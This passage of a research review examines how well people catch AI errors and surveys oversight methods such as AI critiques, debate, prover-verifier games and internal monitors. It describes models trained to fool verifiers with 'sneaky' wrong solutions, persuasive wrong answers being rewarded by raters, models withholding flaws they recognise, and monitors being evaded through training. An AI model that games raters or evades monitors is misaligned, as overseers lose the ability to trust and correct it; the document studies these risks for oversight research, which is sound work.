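Peer review, by contrast, has failed to stop some invented citations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes 100 of them in papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They appeared in at least 53 of the 5,290 accepted papers, or about 1%. Three to five experts reviewed each paper, so the citations got through at least 159 expert reviews. Many of these reviewers studied the kind of AI system that presumably produced the citations.

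*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers at six recent conferences on language technology, and most of these papers had been accepted. It suggests that reviewers with heavy workloads may not have time to verify references.

These searches can't give a detection rate either. Charlotin's database contains invented citations that someone caught, while searches of accepted papers find those that reviewers missed. Conferences rarely publish rejected papers or full records of their reviews, so nobody knows how many invented citations reviewers caught.

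Reviewers who don't check references aren't necessarily careless. If 1% of papers contain an invented citation, a reviewer with five papers has about a 5% chance of receiving at least one such paper, and may have to check dozens of sources in each paper to find it.

In a small experiment for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), ten experts examined AI answers to scholarly questions, first without guidance and then with a list of error types. Without the list, they rarely caught invented citation details, and then only by chance, as when one expert noticed mistakes in their own name. With the list, five of the ten found them.

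This was a larger improvement than Schooler and colleagues' hints produced, although ten people are too few for a precise comparison. The hints explained how to weigh weak signs in a description, while the list directed experts to something they could check. Knowing that a citation might be invented apparently helped the experts little until they had a reason to look at it.

### Code

Programming is a promising field for the third view because programmers can check code by running it. The best-known study of how well they spot errors in a chatbot's answers is now mainly of historical interest. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir and colleagues analysed ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, and found that 52% contained incorrect information. Twelve programmers then compared some of these answers with human ones and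 overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

The programmers were worse at catching errors they could verify only by running the code or consulting documentation. They also sometimes preferred ChatGPT's answers for their thoroughness and polished language, so style had some influence, as the first two views would predict.

Running the code may not reveal a bug. In Wen and colleagues' study, faulty programs passed the judges' tests. Current models write far better code than the ChatGPT of 2023, but we can't infer from this whether programmers notice a larger or smaller share of the remaining bugs. As programs get longer and reviewers read less of each one, that share could fall even while the number of bugs per program drops.

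### Medical answers and specialist reasoning

Most people can't test a medical answer the way a programmer tests code. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar and colleagues asked 300 people without medical training to rate answers to health questions. Doctors had written some of the answers, and a language model had written the others. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into more and less accurate groups. Participants rated the less accurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice.

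They rated the more accurate AI answers higher than the doctors', so their ratings may partly reflect accuracy. But the study measured trust, not how often people pick out wrong answers. It also doesn't show whether doctors would have done better reading the same answers without being told to look for mistakes.

Some training in a subject may not be enough for people to catch AI errors in it. Dang and Nguyen, in *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, report on coursework in which 211 second-year students at a British business school had to identify errors in ChatGPT-3.5's answers on econometrics, the statistics that economists use. Only about 20% succeeded, even though the students knew there were errors to find, had studied the material, and could earn marks for finding them.

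That figure is uncertain, because the paper says in one place that 20% of the students failed. The low success rate is more likely to be correct, since Dang and Nguyen later told some of the students about it in a follow-up survey. If so, a warning and an incentive to check did little for most students. They had to know enough econometrics to recognise a wrong step in the argument, whereas someone can catch an invented case by looking it up. On the third view, both their k and their s were low.

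### A scientist supervising AI agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) studied an expert working with much newer AI. One scientist directed a team of agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, at an X-ray facility in New York. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A lead agent passed the scientist's goals to specialist agents that operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and reported the results. After three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours, an automated audit traced who had introduced each error and who had caught it.

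The scientist caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors in the three sessions. The combined figures in the last column are calculated from the published counts.

| Session | Lead agent's errors caught by the scientist | Specialist agents' errors | All agents' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 of 53 (23%) | 3 of 24 (12%) | 15 of 77 (19%) |
| Second | 4 of 73 (5%) | 8 of 64 (12%) | 12 of 137 (9%) |
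| Third | 11 of 64 (17%) | 15 of 57 (26%) | 26 of 121 (21%) |

These shares count only the errors that somebody caught, so the scientist's true detection rate was lower if any errors went unnoticed. The low shares don't mean the scientist was careless, because agents caught the rest of the counted errors, often before the scientist could have seen them. The scientist also wrote less than 1% of the text the team exchanged and could hardly have read all the rest during a session.

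The scientist did catch some errors, but doing so often required scientific judgement or a look at the results. In the third session, the scientist asked for a minimum distance of 0.01 mm between measurements, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then saw on a plot that the measurements still lay on a grid with 0.05 mm spacing, and a specialist agent found and corrected the fault.

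The agents could more easily catch mistakes in code, logs and one another's reports. They also caught some of the scientist's own errors, including a value wrong by a factor of ten. In the second session, when the lead agent had a much smaller working memory, the specialist agents corrected many of its statements about their programs.

This division of work supports the third view, because each participant mostly caught errors that conflicted with what they knew or could inspect. But the study followed one scientist and one AI system at one facility. The audit also relied on an AI model to interpret the messages, although a human reviewer who checked 21 accounts of corrections agreed with 18 of them.

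### Omissions

An answer can leave out a side effect, a legal exception or a failed experiment without containing a false sentence, so checking each sentence won't reveal the omission. To notice it, a reader needs to know what a complete answer would include or find a source that has the missing information.

None of these experiments measured how often readers notice omissions in AI text. Shoufan and Esmaeil's students noticed some, since 14% of their comments about problems described answers as incomplete, too general or irrelevant. We can't tell from those comments how many omissions they missed. The closest experimental evidence is from Skitka and colleagues' simulated flight, in which students missed many of the events that their computer aid failed to flag. But those students could see the missing information on their instruments, whereas someone reading a chatbot's summary usually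 doesn't have it.

### Predictions and results

The completed table separates general readers from people with relevant training because the two groups should differ if the third view is right. "No evidence" means none of the studies above measured detection in that group.

| Kind of error | General readers | People with relevant training | View that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaring falsehood | 48% caught, 57% with a warning | No evidence | Carry-over or knowledge |
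| Small, plausible falsehood | 25% caught, 32% with a warning | No evidence | All three fit |
| Invented citation | No evidence | Rarely caught unprompted; found by 5 of 10 experts with a list | Knowledge and checking |
| Code bug | No evidence | 39% overlooked, in a small study of an old model | Knowledge and checking, weakly |
| Reasoning slip in a specialist field | No detection rate; inaccurate medical answers rated about as highly as doctors' | About 20% of econometrics students succeeded; no rate for full experts | Undecided |
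| Omission | No evidence | No evidence | Undecided |

No row compares general readers with experts on the same errors, which would be the most direct test of whether the errors people catch depend on their knowledge.

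## What this means for supervising AI on hard tasks

People supervise AI by reviewing its work before anyone uses it and by rating its answers so that developers can train it, and both depend on noticing errors. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to do this on tasks that people can't judge reliably alone, and most of their methods use AI to help the human judge. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) states the assumption behind this approach: people can judge the help more easily than the task itself. For example, it is easier to confirm a bug that someone has pointed out than to find it.

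### Why a missed error counts twice

When a reviewer misses an error, it reaches the people who use the work. Raters who miss errors during training also reward them, because developers train the model to produce more of what raters approve. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warns that if raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this training will teach models only to sound truthful.

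Here is an illustrative rater.

| Answer | Share the rater approves |
|---|---|
| Correct, plainly written | 60% |
| Wrong, plainly written | 41% |
| Wrong, persuasively written | 65% |

She is a poor judge, but as long as all the answers are plain, training favours correct answers over wrong ones by 19 points. If the model learns to write its wrong answers in a persuasive style, training favours them over plain correct answers by 5 points.

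The 41% and 65% are rounded from a study by Wen and colleagues, and are the rates at which judges approved wrong answers to story questions before and after the model was trained. Critics later found flaws in the study's set-up. The 60% is an assumption, although judges in the yield sign study accepted real descriptions at that rate. The example also assumes that correct answers stay plain.

Suppose instead that the persuasive style also raises approval of correct answers, to 80%. A model that can answer correctly would then get the most approval by doing so persuasively. But a model that writes plainly and is right half the time gets approval for 50.5% of its answers. Learning to be right every time would raise that to 60%, while learning to be persuasive without becoming more accurate would raise it to 72.5%. Training would therefore reward the change in style more than twice as much as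 the change in accuracy.

To correct this, an oversight method has to get raters to approve persuasive errors much less often than correct answers, without making them reject correct answers too. It can do this without catching every error.

### Critiques written by AI

In the simplest method, a model criticises an answer and a person decides which criticisms are right. Saunders and colleagues had people look for flaws in short summaries of stories and articles, some of which contained a flaw the writer had planted and tried to hide. People working alone found 27% of the planted flaws, and people who could see eight criticisms written by a model found 45%.

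About 71% of the criticisms people submitted with the model's help were valid, compared with 73% without it. People submitted more criticisms with help, though, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.2 per summary to about 0.4. A rater with this kind of help would probably reject more wrong answers and also a few more right ones.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried the method on computer code at OpenAI. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out bugs. It caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. The reviewers made fewer comments, and some didn't know the software libraries involved.

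CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. When reviewers edited its criticisms, the resulting reviews covered about as many real problems as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer nonexistent ones.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had marked "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who read its criticism agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters who saw no criticism lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and a fluent criticism may persuade a reader even when it is wrong. Training might have rewarded any real flaws in these answers.

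An AI's criticism provides evidence if the reviewer checks it, for instance by running the code on the input that supposedly breaks it. If she accepts the criticism because it sounds expert, she is again judging AI text by its wording.

### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. The method depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, a debater that relies on a false claim should lose to an opponent that exposes it.

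Michael and colleagues tested the idea with human debaters, most of them from a university debating team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Other judges instead questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers had assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate had no advantage over the single adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions and did find an advantage with AI debaters.

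More recent experiments use facts about the world instead of stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19. The newest human study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. The table shows the share of human judgments that were right.

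| Study | Debaters | Before or without help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | AI | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | 41% to 51% | 49% | 58% |

Judges were 9 or 10 points more accurate with debate than with the single adviser each time, but their overall accuracy varied much more. They did best when the debaters could quote from a story and the judges knew the quotations were real. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, the debater on the wrong side could make up a version of the story in which its answer was correct. So when judges can't trust the quotations, debate relies mostly on persuasion rather than evidence.

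Carro and colleagues' result is also less secure than the others. Their percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and 80 heard one adviser. In groups of that size, 58% is not clearly better than guessing, and the 9-point gap between debate and adviser could be chance. The rise from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate is better established. When the researchers combined several people's judgments in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

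Debate also addresses the problem in the rater example. In experiments with AI judges, Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several arguments. This made judges more accurate when they heard a debate but less accurate when they heard a single adviser, because persuasive arguments helped advisers on the wrong side more than those on the right side. In a debate, an equally skilled opponent can answer a persuasive falsehood.

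However, the single adviser is a weak baseline, because researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half the time. A chatbot normally gives the answer it rates most likely, so a user who accepts its answers will be right as often as it is. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they would by simply asking a modern model for its answer.

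### Cross-examination and second interviews

In AI debate, as in cross-examination, one party tries to expose weaknesses in what another has said. A cross-examining lawyer usually has documents and other witnesses to draw on, while two AI debaters are often copies of one model. If neither copy has the information that would expose an error, the debate won't reveal it. The debaters also argue for assigned sides, so a debate is more like two lawyers' closing speeches than testimony. When Khan and colleagues let human judges question the debaters, the judges were no more accurate than those who only read the debate.

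Recchia and colleagues came closer to a real cross-examination. In their first study, 192 people each talked with GPT-3.5 about four hard questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's direct answer was wrong for exactly one of each person's four. Participants knew that it was right most of the time. The researchers suggested tactics to them, such as asking for specific facts before asking for the answer, and asking about each option in a separate conversation.

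Participants got 55% of the questions right before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have got 75% by accepting the model's direct answers. The direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants reached the right one in 72 of them. In 20 of those 72, the model gave the right answer when they asked. In 40, about a fifth of the 192, participants succeeded through skilful questioning, either drawing out contradictions or piecing the answer together from the model's replies.

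Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the model's direct answer was wrong, though not clearly better overall (73% against 69%).

Looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge. A questioner who already has evidence is in a much stronger position, like the police recruits trained in the strategic use of evidence.

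Repeated sampling, in which a user asks a model the same question several times, is like interviewing a witness again. A witness remembers her first interview, so she may repeat what she said then, and a false memory can gain detail with each retelling. A model usually has no record of its earlier answers when a user starts a new conversation, so memory can't explain why they agree. In this respect, sampling is the better test. But every answer comes from the same training, so agreement may only mean that the model makes the same error consistently. Asking again within one conversation removes the advantage, because the earlier answer influences the next.

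Sampling gives the reader a cue that no single answer contains. It doesn't bring in any outside evidence.

### Answers that are easier to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make the answers themselves easier to judge. They trained two models on school maths problems with known answers. The smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger one, the prover, earned rewards in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. The researchers then retrained the verifier on a mix of solutions that included the new ones, and repeated the process.

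Human judges had 45 seconds to assess each solution. When the researchers trained the prover only to get the right answer, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and judges became slower and less accurate. When they also trained it to convince the verifier, judges became faster and more accurate on its helpful solutions. The errors in its sneaky solutions became subtler and judges caught fewer of them, but that result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as possibly flawed.

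This prover's solutions were clearer, but it got fewer problems right than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check, which eliminated the tax in the paper's experiments.

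A reader can verify each step of a clear mathematical solution without trusting the author. The same isn't true of factual claims, because even if a model described an invented court case perfectly clearly, a reader would still have to look it up. Training of this kind also needs problems whose right answers the developers already know, and these are scarce for the tasks that most need oversight.

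### Splitting a task into parts

A person who can't judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge its parts. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this on a routine legal task. A court can give a default judgment against someone who never responds to a lawsuit, but it should first confirm that the claim meets certain requirements. An AI assistant gave a separate recommendation for each requirement, citing the documents.

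In the human study, which included 204 cases, people with the assistant worked faster than people without it and rejected more of the claims that had major defects. On six of the seven requirements, they were at least as good at finding what they were looking for. They sometimes relied on the assistant too much but still caught most of its mistakes. Each citation pointed to a passage, so they could check a recommendation by reading that passage instead of judging how the recommendation sounded.

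Splitting the task helped much less in Recchia and colleagues' second study. They paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 hard questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of the freelancers received a list of smaller questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written. Those with the list got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought that only about 40% of the smaller questions were likely to lead a non-expert somewhere useful.

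The two results are compatible because the law had already divided the court's task into parts that someone could settle from the file, whereas GPT-4 had to guess which parts of its own answer were doubtful. Even a good list of parts has gaps, and a reviewer who approves every part listed may not notice that one is missing.

The freelancers' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what people already believe. A freelancer who confirmed one claim in a wrong answer may have taken this as support for its conclusion. Ten others who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also got 73% right. Supervisors might therefore do better if they form their own view before reading the model's answer.

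### Helpers make mistakes, and reviewers run out of time

All these methods use AI to check AI, so the helper may have the same gaps as the model it is checking. A critic trained on the same data may accept the same false claim. A different company's model may help, but models that learned from much the same text may also share errors.

Invented flaws become a bigger problem as real ones become rarer. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 2% of 1,000 answers are wrong, it will flag 16 wrong answers and 98 right ones. A reviewer who finds that about six in seven warnings are false may well stop reading them.

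People also need time to check the AI's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Developers submit changes to a program as "pull requests", which a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

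| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. On the third view of detection, a reviewer can't catch an unfamiliar error in something she never checks, so the 68% limits what people at this company could have caught. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The automated reviews may have caught enough errors, the code may have contained fewer, or some may not have been discovered. He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they note that many defects don't lead to reversals.

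*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar trend in open-source AI projects, where human review fell as signs of automation increased. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. For contributors called "fleet operators", presumably people running many AI agents at once, the share reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

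Companies can respond by having AI do the judging too, but Carro and colleagues' results suggest some caution. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance, and most of the other AI judges showed no clear gain.

### Monitors that read internal activity

Another approach is to monitor the calculations inside the model instead of the wording of its answer. This might detect that the model has low confidence in a claim it stated flatly, or that it is pursuing a goal the answer doesn't mention.

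The simplest signal of this kind is a model's internal confidence. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers did. But its AUC was 0.75 to 0.78, so a monitor that relied on it alone would still miss many errors or raise many false alarms.

A monitor can detect an error only if the error shows in the model's internal activity. If a model has learned a false birthday as firmly as a true one, that activity may look the same for both. Like a rater, a monitor could also lose its value if developers trained a model to satisfy it, because the training would reward both honest answers and errors that the monitor misses.

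### Reasons for optimism and pessimism

Optimists can point out that people improved with help in several very different experiments. Critiques helped people find two-thirds more planted flaws. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was about the same for stories, COVID-19 claims and little-known science. Judges also have some sense of when they are right. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who read debates were right 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100, compared with 61% overall. A supervisor could act on the confident judgments and send the rest to an expert.

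Better models may also be better at helping people find errors. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but that their ability to criticise their own answers improved faster.

Pessimists can reply that these gains start from a low level and that the gap between people and AI is growing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise flaws in their own answers that they didn't state, and the gap between recognising and stating flaws was not clearly smaller in larger models. The people in these experiments also usually had plenty of time for each item, unlike He and colleagues'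 reviewers.

The optimists have the better case when a helper can point people to something they can open, run or recalculate, such as a quotation from a story or a citation to a court file. But the pessimists have the stronger case for much of the hardest work people will want from AI, such as a long research plan or a forecast, because the helper can only offer more argument, at least until someone finds a way to break the work into checkable parts.

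### What a supervisor should measure

A supervisor can learn her team's catch rate by planting errors, as Saunders, McAleese and their colleagues did. Counting the errors the team finds isn't enough, because she doesn't know how many they missed. At OpenAI, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that a model had written and described each one in writing, so that others could later tell whether a reviewer had found it.

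Planted errors also give a rough estimate of how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 100 planted errors of one kind and find nine real errors of the same kind. If the planted and real errors are equally hard to catch, there were about 20 real errors, and the reviewers missed about 11.

Planted errors and real ones may not be equally hard to catch. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were harder to spot, and more serious on average, than real bugs that people had caught before. A test made only of real errors that people had already caught would be too easy, so a supervisor could use both kinds and report the results separately.

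She should also record the catch rate separately for each type of error, because people who catch most invented citations may miss most misleading descriptions of real ones. She can test for omissions by deleting a necessary warning or exception and seeing whether anyone asks for it. She should measure how often people flag errors in sound work, too.

The rate of planted errors also matters. Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so if half the items in a test contain errors, reviewers may look much better than they are in ordinary work. But when errors are rare, measuring the catch rate precisely takes many items. If the true catch rate is 50%, a test with 20 planted errors has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way, and one with 100 has a margin of about 10. At one planted error per hundred items, a test with 100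 errors would need 10,000 items.

Recchia and colleagues' results suggest comparing the team's accuracy with its accuracy if everyone accepted the AI's answer. If the team does no better, the review adds work without improving accuracy.

A supervisor can plant the same error in two versions, one worded confidently and one hesitantly. If reviewers catch the hesitant version much more often, they are relying on the wording, and their catch rate may fall when a new model writes differently. The supervisor should repeat the test whenever the model changes.
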